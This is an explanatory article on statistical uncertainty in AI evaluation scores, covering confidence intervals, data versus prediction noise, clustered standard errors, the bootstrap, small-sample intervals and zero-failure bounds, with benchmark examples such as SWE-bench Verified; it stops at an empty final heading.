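# Statistical uncertainty in AI evaluation scores: intervals, LLM-judge error and multiple testing

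## What does an evaluation score estimate, and what makes it uncertain?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of questions, a grader marks each answer, and the evaluator reports the share that are correct. A "question" may be a multiple-choice item from a physics exam, a bug to fix in a software project, or a task the model carries out as an agent, using software tools over many steps. A published set of such questions is a benchmark. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, customers use them to choose a product, and researchers use them to track progress in the field, often based on differences of two or three percentage points.

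An evaluation score is an estimate. A different set of questions would have given a different score, and a second run of the same model on the same questions usually would too. Other sciences routinely report a margin of error with such numbers, but AI developers were late to do so. Miller observed in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that the industry put the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead was more than chance.

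A model that answers 500 questions once each and gets 400 right scores 80%. That score can estimate either of two quantities, and its margin of error depends on which one the evaluator wants to estimate.

### Two accuracies

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) named these two quantities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Benchmark accuracy* is the model's expected score on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. In this example, it is the average score the model would reach if the evaluator gave it the same 500 questions over and over. *Generalized accuracy* is the model's expected score on the wider population of questions that the 500 represent. The best single estimate of both is 80%.

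Error bars are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy because they also account for variation in the choice of questions. To repeat a measurement of benchmark accuracy, the evaluator uses the same 500 questions, and only the model's answers can change. To repeat a measurement of generalized accuracy, the evaluator draws 500 new questions, and an easier set could raise the score even if the model always answers a given question the same way. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of the publication, warns in a note to a chart of scores on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond.

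Statisticians disagree about which target should be the default. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population", because people are interested in the underlying skill. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, goes further and accepts the fixed set of questions as a target only in special cases, such as a driving theory test with published questions or a list of famous open problems. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, accepts the fixed set more widely, as the right target for reporting a result on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, or auditing an item bank. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, likewise treat a benchmark as a finite population and aim to estimate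 a model's accuracy on it.

Narrow error bars are enough if the evaluator claims only that "the model solves 80% of this benchmark". The claim that "the model solves 80% of problems like these" needs the wide ones, and most readers take the first claim to mean the second. The broader claim also assumes that the questions are a random sample of the population, which is rarely strictly true. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, built a coding test from the most recent public problems on the practice site LeetCode. They concede that this is a census of one period rather than a random draw, and that treating it as a sample from a population is an idealisation.

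### Data noise and prediction noise

Wang also names the two sources of variation. *Data noise* comes from which questions happened to be sampled, and *prediction noise* comes from a model answering the same question differently on different runs.

Wang illustrates data noise with 100 true-or-false questions. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52, and both would give the same answers on every run, so there is no prediction noise. B's higher score is still not reliable evidence that it is the better model. If A can answer half of the population the questions are drawn from, the number it gets right in a draw of 100 has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 5, so a gap of 2 is not unusual.

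Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured prediction noise directly in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three models, each in two agent programs, and ran every set-up ten times without changes on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding tasks drawn from reported problems in open-source Python projects. The highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Setting the temperature (the parameter that controls how randomly a model picks its next word) to zero did not remove this variation: Qwen3-32B still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Floating-point rounding and the way servers batch requests are enough to make an agent take different steps, and the runs usually diverge early.

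The two noises add up exactly. Write $A$ for the score on one question, $x$ for the question and $\epsilon$ for the randomness in the model's answer. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the law of total variance states that

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big].$$

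The first term on the right is the data variance: how much the model's expected score differs from question to question. The second is the prediction variance: how much the score on one question varies between runs, averaged over questions. When every answer is simply right (1) or wrong (0), and $p_i$ is the probability that the model solves question $i$, with mean $\bar p$ over $N$ questions, this becomes

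$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i).$$

The total depends only on overall accuracy, so at 80% it is always 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The split depends on the individual $p_i$, and it differs greatly between three imaginary models with the same expected score of 400 out of 500. The last two columns give the standard error for a single run per question. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates over repeated sampling.

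| How the model does on the 500 questions | Data variance | Prediction variance | Standard error, generalized accuracy | Standard error, benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 always solved, 100 never | 0.16 | 0 | 1.8 points | 0 |
| 350 always solved, 50 never, 100 half the time | 0.11 | 0.05 | 1.8 points | 1.0 point |
| Every question solved with probability 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |

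In the top row, one run gives the benchmark accuracy exactly. Ye uses a similar extreme case, in which half the problems are always solved and half never are, to show that a method designed for the wider population will put an error bar around a number that has no sampling noise.

One run per question cannot tell the evaluator which row applies, since 400 right answers look the same in all three. Two or three runs can. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times each on 99 problems and found that, on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of them, which is close to the middle row. For the median model, data noise made up about three quarters of the variance of a single run. That limits what repetition can buy. With $K$ runs per question, the variance of the average score is

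$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\text{data variance} + \frac{\text{prediction variance}}{K}\right),$$

so extra runs wear down the second term and leave the first alone. In the middle row of the table, even endless repetition only takes the standard error for generalized accuracy from 1.8 points to 1.5. Zhou and colleagues put the most that repetition could narrow an interval at 14% for their median model and 23% for the most variable one.

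Those figures come from one coding test at a low temperature of 0.3. In Miller's textbook example, where the $p_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, prediction noise makes up two thirds of the variance. The split also can't be inferred from the average score. NIST's announcement compares two groups of questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one on reading small tables and one on judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models averaged roughly 83% on both, but on the table questions they were more consistent when answering the same question repeatedly, and their accuracy varied more from one question to the next.

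An interval that ignores the distinction between generalized accuracy and benchmark accuracy can be wrong for both. An evaluator who runs 99 problems five times each has 495 results. Zhou and colleagues found that treating these as 495 independent questions gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for generalized accuracy and about twice as wide as it should be for benchmark accuracy.

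### What an error bar means

A *confidence interval* is a range produced by a method meant to contain the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. If a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, the usual interval for its generalized accuracy extends about two standard errors either side of the score, from 76.5% to 83.5%. *Coverage* is the share of repetitions in which the interval actually contains the true value. A method labelled 95% may have a coverage of only 85%, in which case its intervals are too narrow.

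The 95% describes how often the procedure produces an interval containing the true value over many uses, provided every assumption behind it holds. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that a particular interval either contains the true value or does not, so it does not follow that the model's accuracy has a 95% probability of lying between 76.5% and 83.5%. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how people interpret such results. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and about 2% recognised all six as false. Experience made no real difference. Other researchers have criticised the questionnaire's wording, but later surveys that used it found similar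 misunderstandings.

If a second team repeats an evaluation with 500 fresh questions from the same population, its score will land inside the first team's 95% interval less than 95% of the time, because the second score has noise of its own. Greenland and colleagues put the figure at 83% for two equally precise estimates. A score just outside the first interval is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed.

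People want a probability statement about the accuracy itself, which a *credible interval* provides. It is a range that has a stated probability of containing the true value, given the data and a *prior*, which describes how plausible each value was before the data came in. With 500 questions and a prior that favours no value, the credible interval is nearly the same as the confidence interval, but with 20 questions the prior can matter a good deal.

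The same methods can test a specific claim. Suppose an older model has a generalized accuracy of exactly 75%, and the evaluator wants to know whether a new model's accuracy differs. The *null hypothesis* is the assumption under test, usually that there is no difference. Here, it is that the new model's accuracy is also 75%. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as far from the null hypothesis's prediction as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions are true. For 400 correct answers out of 500, it is about 0.01. This is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, because the calculation assumes that it is. By convention, analysts call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A *false positive* is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true, and with that threshold it happens in 5% of tests of true null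 hypotheses.

### Errors that more questions remove, and errors that they leave

Everything so far concerns variance, the scatter of a score around its average. Adding questions reduces variance, but halving the standard error takes four times as many. *Bias* is the gap between that average and the truth, and adding questions does not reduce it. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects one correct answer in twenty and never accepts a wrong one. A model that scores 80% then has a true accuracy of about 84.2%. Increasing the number of questions from 500 to 50,000 lowers the standard error to 0.18 points, but the interval is still centered around 80%, more than twenty standard errors below the true accuracy.

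Anyone who reports a score faces three problems. The first is having too few questions. Dobriban, in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), points out that good new questions are expensive and hard to keep out of training data, so evaluators borrow human exams such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, which has only six problems a year. On 30 questions, the standard error of an 80% score is about 7 points, and the usual method for computing an interval starts to become unreliable. The second problem is an imperfect grader. A chain of reasoning is harder to check than a number, so evaluators often use another language model, an *LLM judge*, to do the marking, and its mistakes can bias the score. The third is making too many comparisons. A threshold that allows one false positive in twenty tests allows about five in a hundred, and an evaluator who then reports only the best results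 violates an assumption that Greenland and colleagues stress, which is that nobody chose a result for presentation because of how it came out.

### What no interval covers

Statistical methods exist for all three of those problems, but they do not help when the questions themselves are flawed. A standard error measures only how much scores vary, not whether the answers were in the model's training data, whether the answer key is right, or whether the tasks resemble the work people care about.

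SWE-bench Verified has had all of these problems. It grades a code change by running software tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI built this version of the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each candidate problem, and developers then cited it in successive model releases. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, the ones that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution could lack; one test imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the task. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the task description.

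OpenAI chose those 138 tasks because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% is weak evidence about the other 362. Still, about 82 tasks were flawed, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed those and solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. A score of 400 out of 500 has an interval of 76.5% to 83.5% whether or not the tests are flawed. Running the model ten more times would not reveal the flaws either, since correct solutions would fail on the same tasks each time.

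Contamination has the opposite effect and raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on release notes for a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task never specified. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. The sizes of both errors vary from model to model, and nobody can separate them using the published numbers. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its tracking page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

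Passing the tests also doesn't mean that a code change is good enough to merge. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers of three of the projects to review changes that had passed, and they found many that were not good enough. The tasks are also small. The reference fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines of code on average. Even with perfect tests and an uncontaminated model, generalized accuracy on this benchmark would be accuracy on short repairs to well-known Python projects. Estimating what share of a programmer's job a model can do requires a different kind of evidence, which a larger sample of the same tasks would not supply.

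## How is a confidence interval computed for one score?

The interval of 76.5% to 83.5% for 400 correct answers out of 500 follows from two facts about averages. One is that the variances of independent quantities add up. If $N$ questions are independent draws from a population, and the score on a single question has variance $\sigma^2$, then the sum of the $N$ scores has variance $N\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $N$ to get the average divides the variance by $N^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/N$. The standard error is the square root of that:

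$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The other fact is the central limit theorem. The average of many independent scores roughly follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), however the scores on single questions are distributed. A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so the 95% interval is the average score $\bar s$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

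The evaluator does not know $\sigma$ but can estimate it from the spread of the scores $s_i$:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2.$$

When every answer is either right or wrong, the sample variance of the question scores is almost exactly $\bar s(1-\bar s)$. For 400 out of 500, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/500}$, or 1.79 points, and 1.96 times that is 3.5 points. Miller recommends this calculation as the default, and asks evaluators to print the standard error in parentheses under each score, together with the number of questions. The central limit theorem needs a large sample, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred questions.

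Because of the square root, precision is expensive. For a model that scores 80%:

| Questions | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | ± 7.8 points |
| 500 | 1.8 points | ± 3.5 points |
| 2,000 | 0.9 points | ± 1.8 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | ± 0.8 points |

An interval of ± 1 point requires about 6,150 questions. The width also depends on the score. With 500 questions, the interval is widest at a score of 50% (± 4.4 points) and narrows to ± 1.9 points at a score of 95%.

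The shortcut $\bar s(1-\bar s)$ works only for right-or-wrong marking. Suppose the grader gives partial credit, and a model gets full marks on half of the 500 questions and 0.6 on the other half. The average is still 80%, but the scores are much less spread out, so the interval is ± 1.8 points instead of ± 3.5. Miller found that Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models also applied the shortcut to partial-credit scores, which made those intervals too wide.

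### Questions that come in groups

A reading test may ask five questions about each passage. A model that misreads the passage will probably get several of them wrong, so the five scores are not independent. The variance of their sum is larger than the sum of their variances because each pair of related questions adds a covariance term, which measures how much the two scores tend to vary together.

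Let each group contain $m$ questions, and let $r$ be the correlation between the scores of two questions in the same group. Each question has $m-1$ companions, and each companion adds $r\sigma^2$ to the variance of the sum. The variance of the average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\big[1+(m-1)r\big].$$

Survey statisticians call the bracketed term the *design effect*. Leslie Kish introduced it in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters, such as households. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models. The correlation $r$ is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. If the groups differ in size, the average size is a reasonable value for $m$.

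Suppose the 500 questions are about 100 passages, with five questions each and a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt 3$, from 1.79 to 3.10 points. The interval becomes ± 6.1 points, from 73.9% to 86.1%. The effective number of samples, as defined in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), is the number of questions divided by the design effect, or 167 here. With a correlation of 1, it would be only 100, one for each passage.

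In practice, nobody has to estimate $r$. Miller borrows the *clustered standard error* from the social sciences, which uses the scores directly. In a compact form, with $c$ standing for a group, it is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_{i}-\bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

The evaluator adds up the deviations from the average within each group, squares each group's total, and then sums the squares. At an average of 80%, a right answer deviates by +0.2 and a wrong answer by −0.8. A passage with all five answers wrong has a total deviation of −4, which adds 16 to the sum. Five wrong answers to unrelated questions would add 5 × 0.64 = 3.2. A passage with four right answers and one wrong adds nothing, because the deviations cancel.

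Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests, and MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column is a rough estimate of the correlation, inferred from Miller's ratios and the average group size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Implied $r$ |
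|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.5 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.1 |

DROP has about 16 questions per passage, and scores within a passage are highly correlated, so ignoring this grouping makes the interval a third as wide as it should be. RACE-H has three or four questions per passage and a low correlation, so correcting for the grouping barely changes the interval.

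Intervals can widen much more when a benchmark generates its questions from templates. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests whether models can recommend maintenance for industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and the correlation within a rule is about 0.9, so the design effect is about 40. At a score of 75%, the interval grows from ± 1.2 points to ± 7.5, and the whole benchmark is only as precise as about 130 independent questions. Three leading models scored within one point of each other, and the paper concludes that the benchmark cannot separate them, although comparing them question by question could detect smaller differences than comparing their separate intervals.

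Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's advice, recommends clustering on the unit of randomization, meaning whatever the benchmark's builders would draw afresh for a new edition. For a reading test, that is the passage. Correlation within a group is not enough to make it a cluster. If an exam always covers physics, chemistry and biology, those subjects are not clusters, even if a model's scores are more alike within a subject than across subjects, because a new edition would cover the same three.

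Clustered standard errors also need a fairly large number of groups to be reliable. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a rule of thumb from econometrics that these standard errors are too small with fewer than about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, tests that should produce false positives 5% of the time produce them 8% to 12% of the time. A benchmark with 5,000 questions about 15 documents has this problem because it has only 15 groups.

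### Several answers to each question

Repeated answers to one question are also a group. Averaging $K$ answers to each question divides the prediction variance by $K$ but does not change the data variance. The model in the middle row of the earlier table solves 100 of the 500 questions half the time. Its prediction variance is 0.05 and its data variance is 0.11, so averaging five answers per question narrows the interval for generalized accuracy only from ± 3.5 points to ± 3.0.

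An evaluator who pools all 2,500 answers and treats them as independent gets ± 1.6 points instead of ± 3.0. Two answers to the same question have a correlation equal to the data variance's share of the total, here 0.11/0.16 = 0.69. The design effect is therefore 1 + 4 × 0.69 = 3.75, and multiplying the pooled standard error by its square root widens the interval to ± 3.0 points again. Pooling is wrong for the same reason as ignoring passages, and ecologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. To avoid it, the evaluator can average the $K$ answers to each question and apply the ordinary formula to the 500 averages. According to Anthropic, the open-source evaluation framework Inspect does this when the user sets its "epochs" parameter to repeat each question.

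Miller recommends increasing $K$, the number of answers sampled per question, until the prediction variance divided by $K$ is much smaller than the data variance. In his example of evenly spread probabilities, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, sampling four cuts it by half, and sampling six cuts it by five ninths.

New questions are a better buy than repeats if they cost the same. A budget of $B$ answers pays for $B/K$ questions, and the variance of the score becomes

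$$\frac{K \times \text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}}{B},$$

which is smallest at $K=1$. The model above would have an interval of ± 1.6 points after answering 2,500 different questions once each, about half the width it gets from answering 500 questions five times. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reaches a similar conclusion for the general-knowledge test MMLU. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance there, so Messing's method spends its budget on more questions first. Repeats become worthwhile when the benchmark has no more questions to offer.

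For some multiple-choice tests, the evaluator can remove prediction noise without repeats. If the model answers without written reasoning, Miller suggests using the probability it assigns to the correct letter as the score. This isn't possible for a model that reasons before answering, because its answer depends on which chain of reasoning it happens to produce.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to narrow the interval. Suppose a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question always right or always wrong. The prediction variance disappears, but the data variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions can no longer reduce the total variance. Lowering the temperature may also change the score, so the evaluation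 may be measuring a different system from the one people use. In coding experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview, run in one agent program, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature zero, while Devstral-2 scored almost the same at its usual temperature and at zero.

### The interval for benchmark accuracy

For benchmark accuracy the questions stay fixed, so only prediction noise counts. The evaluator measures how much the answers to each question vary and combines those variances:

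$$\text{SE}_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\hat\sigma_i^2}{K}},$$

where $\hat\sigma_i^2$ is the sample variance of the $K$ answers to question $i$. This requires at least two answers per question. *RecurSciBench* (2026), a benchmark of self-improving research agents, uses this formula, and where a task has only one valid run, it substitutes the average variance of the same agent's other tasks in that field.

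The three calculations give very different results for the model that solves 100 of the 500 questions half the time:

| Method | One answer per question | Five answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized accuracy | ± 3.5 points | ± 3.0 points |
| Benchmark accuracy | ± 2.0 points | ± 0.9 points |
| All answers pooled | ± 3.5 points | ± 1.6 points |

An evaluator with one answer per question could calculate ± 2.0 only if they already knew the prediction variance. The ordinary formula is still safe for benchmark accuracy then, but it gives an interval that is too wide, as Keller and colleagues found on GPQA-Diamond.

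Many evaluators run the whole benchmark several times and report the standard deviation of the total scores. Wang notes that this measures only prediction noise. Every run uses the same questions, so if the set is unusually easy, every total is too high by the same amount. The totals can therefore be close to each other but far from the generalized accuracy. Wang gives Terminal-Bench as an example of this mistake. It has fewer than 100 command-line tasks, and its published confidence intervals cover only prediction noise.

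Whole-run totals also measure prediction noise poorly, because a standard deviation computed from only five numbers is very imprecise. Wang simulated 100 questions with five answers each and estimated the prediction variance both from the five totals and from the question-level formula above. The estimates from the totals had about 500 times the variance of those from the formula, so their typical error was about 22 times as large.

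The two intervals can differ greatly in width. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) ran the model Sonnet 5.5 three times on 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an optical filter. The average score was 0.316 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.011. With the tasks fixed, the 95% interval was 0.305 to 0.326. Allowing for the choice of tasks made it about eight times as wide, from 0.230 to 0.400. A reader who saw only "0.316 ± 0.011" could easily think the benchmark had measured the model's skill at engineering design precisely.

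### The bootstrap

Momeni and colleagues computed their intervals with the *bootstrap*, which replaces the formula with simulation. The evaluator treats the sample of questions as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it. For 500 questions with one score each, the steps are:

1. Draw 500 scores at random from the 500 observed ones, putting each back after drawing it, so that some questions appear several times and others not at all.
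2. Record the average of the 500 drawn scores.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 averages and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

For 400 correct answers out of 500, the bootstrap again gives an interval of about 76.5% to 83.5%. Wang shows that the bootstrap and the formula have the same variance, and Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average. It is useful when the statistic has no simple formula, such as a median, or when the sampling is complicated. It does not make up for a small benchmark, because 20 questions represent a population poorly however many times the evaluator resamples them.

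The resampling has to match how the data were collected. For 100 passages with five questions each, the evaluator draws 100 passages with replacement and keeps all five questions from each one. Drawing single questions would break up the groups and give ± 3.5 points instead of ± 6.1. The Python library *evalci* (2026) has a function for resampling whole groups. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, averages each task's runs and then resamples tasks, because runs of the same task had a correlation of 0.48 in a pilot. Resampling the runs as well is unnecessary, because each task's average already contains the noise of its runs.

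For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator keeps every question and resamples only the answers to each one. With few runs, this makes the interval slightly too narrow. Draws from three runs vary around the average of those three rather than the model's true average on the task, which understates the variance by a third. Applying the question-level formula to the spreads that Momeni and colleagues report for each task gives an interval of 0.303 to 0.329 rather than 0.305 to 0.326.

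Resampling at the wrong level can cause much larger errors. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 15 phone apps with 387 task templates. Each template can start from many configurations, with different user data, visual themes and opening screens, and the agent attempts each configuration several times. The researchers simulated data with this structure and a known true score, then checked how often nominal 95% intervals contained that score. When they resampled only the repeated attempts, the intervals contained it 17% of the time. Resampling configurations as well raised this to 56%, and adding task templates raised it to 95%.

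D'Oro and colleagues don't resample the apps, because they chose the 15 deliberately rather than at random. Their interval therefore describes how well an agent would do on new tasks in those apps. An interval for phone apps in general would have to be wider, and 15 apps would be a small sample for computing it.

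## Which intervals work when there are few questions?

On a small test, the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the score can be clearly wrong. If a model gets 27 of 30 questions right, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/30}$, or 5.5 points, and the interval runs from 79.3% to an impossible 100.7%. If a model never misbehaves in 50 safety trials, its observed failure rate and standard error are both 0, so the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that 50 trials are enough to prove the model never fails.

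Both faults arise because the formula estimates the standard error from the observed score, and that estimate is poor near 0% and 100%. Adding questions only partly fixes the problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, derives a condition which implies that, on any test with at least 14 questions, the interval extends above 100% whenever the model gets one, two or three of them wrong.

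### Three replacements

The *Wilson interval*, from 1927, changes one step. For each candidate accuracy $p$, it uses the standard error that would apply if $p$ were the true accuracy, and it keeps every $p$ that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed score. With $X$ correct answers out of $N$, a score of $\bar s = X/N$ and $z = 1.96$, solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

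$$\frac{X+z^2/2}{N+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{N+z^2}\sqrt{N\bar s(1-\bar s)+\frac{z^2}{4}}.$$

The Wilson interval is centered on the score the model would have with about two more right answers and two more wrong ones. If a model answers 27 of 30 questions correctly, the center is 85.5% and the 95% interval runs from 74.4% to 96.5%. The interval extends further below the observed 90% than above it, and it always stays between 0% and 100%.

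The *Clopper-Pearson interval*, from 1934, does without the bell curve and uses the exact probabilities of each number of correct answers. Its limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

$$\Pr(\text{at least } X \text{ right} \mid p_L)=0.025, \qquad \Pr(\text{at most } X \text{ right} \mid p_U)=0.025,$$

where a model with accuracy $p$ gets exactly $j$ answers right with probability $\frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\,p^j(1-p)^{N-j}$.

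If a model answers 27 of 30 questions correctly, the lower limit is 73.5%, the accuracy at which a model would get 27 or more right 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 97.9%, the accuracy at which it would get 27 or fewer right 2.5% of the time.

The *Beta-Binomial credible interval* starts from a prior. The convenient choice is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. The probability of the data is proportional to $p^X(1-p)^{N-X}$, and multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution, the *posterior*:

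$$\text{Beta}(a,b) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{Beta}(a+X,\; b+N-X).$$

The prior therefore acts like $a$ extra right answers and $b$ extra wrong ones. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats every accuracy as equally plausible. With this prior, 27 right answers and 3 wrong ones give a Beta(28, 4) posterior. Removing 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves a 95% interval of 74.2% to 96.4%.

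| Method | 27 correct out of 30 | 0 failures in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 79.3% to 100.7% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 74.4% to 96.5% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 73.5% to 97.9% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Beta-Binomial, uniform prior | 74.2% to 96.4% | 0.05% to 7.0% |

The 0.05% in the last row is an artifact of cutting both ends off the posterior. If the true failure rate is below 0.05%, no result from 50 trials gives an interval that contains it. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) treats this as a drawback of Bayesian intervals and prefers Wilson's, whose coverage is never zero.

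### Trials with no failures

A model with failure rate $p$ passes all $N$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^N$. Setting this probability to 2.5% and solving for $p$ gives the upper limit of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval when no failures are observed, $1-0.025^{1/N}$, which is 7.1% for 50 trials. A model with a 4% failure rate would still pass all 50 trials 13% of the time.

A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, but when there are zero failures, the lower limit is zero. An evaluator who wants only an upper limit can use the full 5% and solve $(1-p)^N = 0.05$, where $p$ is the failure rate and $N$ is the number of trials. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is close to $3/N$, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 50 trials, the rule gives 6%, and the exact limit is 5.8%. The two-sided upper limit is closer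 to $3.7/N$, so a report should state which limit it uses.

Ruling out a lower failure rate takes more trials. At 95% confidence, ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. Kim, Gu and colleagues point out that near-perfect benchmark scores can hide large differences in reliability. A model that is 99.9% reliable fails about 1,000 times in a million requests, and one that is 99.999% reliable fails about 10 times, but either would probably get a perfect score on 100 questions. Showing that a model has reached the higher level takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

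The same arithmetic applies when a developer reports that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi test the null hypothesis that the model succeeds at least as often as some safety threshold. If the threshold is 5%, 50 attempts without a success are not quite enough to reject the hypothesis, because a model exactly at the threshold would produce that result 7.7% of the time. Fifty-nine are enough, but a safer model with a true rate of 1% would still succeed at least once in 59 attempts 45% of the time, and the evaluator could not clear it. Running 93 attempts and allowing one success clears a model at the threshold about as rarely, but clears the safer model 76% of the time.

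A test is underpowered if it has little chance of detecting an effect that exists. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a capability was absent were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. They also propose a sequential test, which checks the evidence as trials come in and stops once the evidence is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average. All these limits assume independent trials, so 50 attempts at the same five prompts support a much weaker claim than 50 independent trials would.

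### How often the usual interval fails

Statisticians knew the usual interval's faults long before anyone applied it to language models. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated its exact coverage and found that it changes erratically with the true rate and the number of questions. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval covers the true rate 95.2% of the time if that rate is 10.6%, but 91.1% of the time if it is 10.7%. At a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 questions and only 91.9% with 40.

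The jumps occur because the number of failures is a whole number. At a true failure rate of 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 trials and 79.2% with 592. One failure in 591 trials gives an interval with an upper limit of 0.5006%, which just includes the true rate, while one failure in 592 gives an upper limit of 0.4997%, which just misses it. About 15% of samples have exactly one failure, so coverage drops by about 15 percentage points.

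Textbooks often say the usual interval is safe if the expected numbers of right and wrong answers are both at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues reject such rules because, with 40 questions and a true rate of 50%, both numbers are 20 but coverage is only 91.9%. For 40 questions or fewer, they recommend Wilson's interval or the *Jeffreys interval*, a Beta-Binomial interval with the prior Beta(½, ½). For larger samples, they prefer a shortcut by Agresti and Coull, which adds two right and two wrong answers and then applies the usual formula.

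### Simulations for language models

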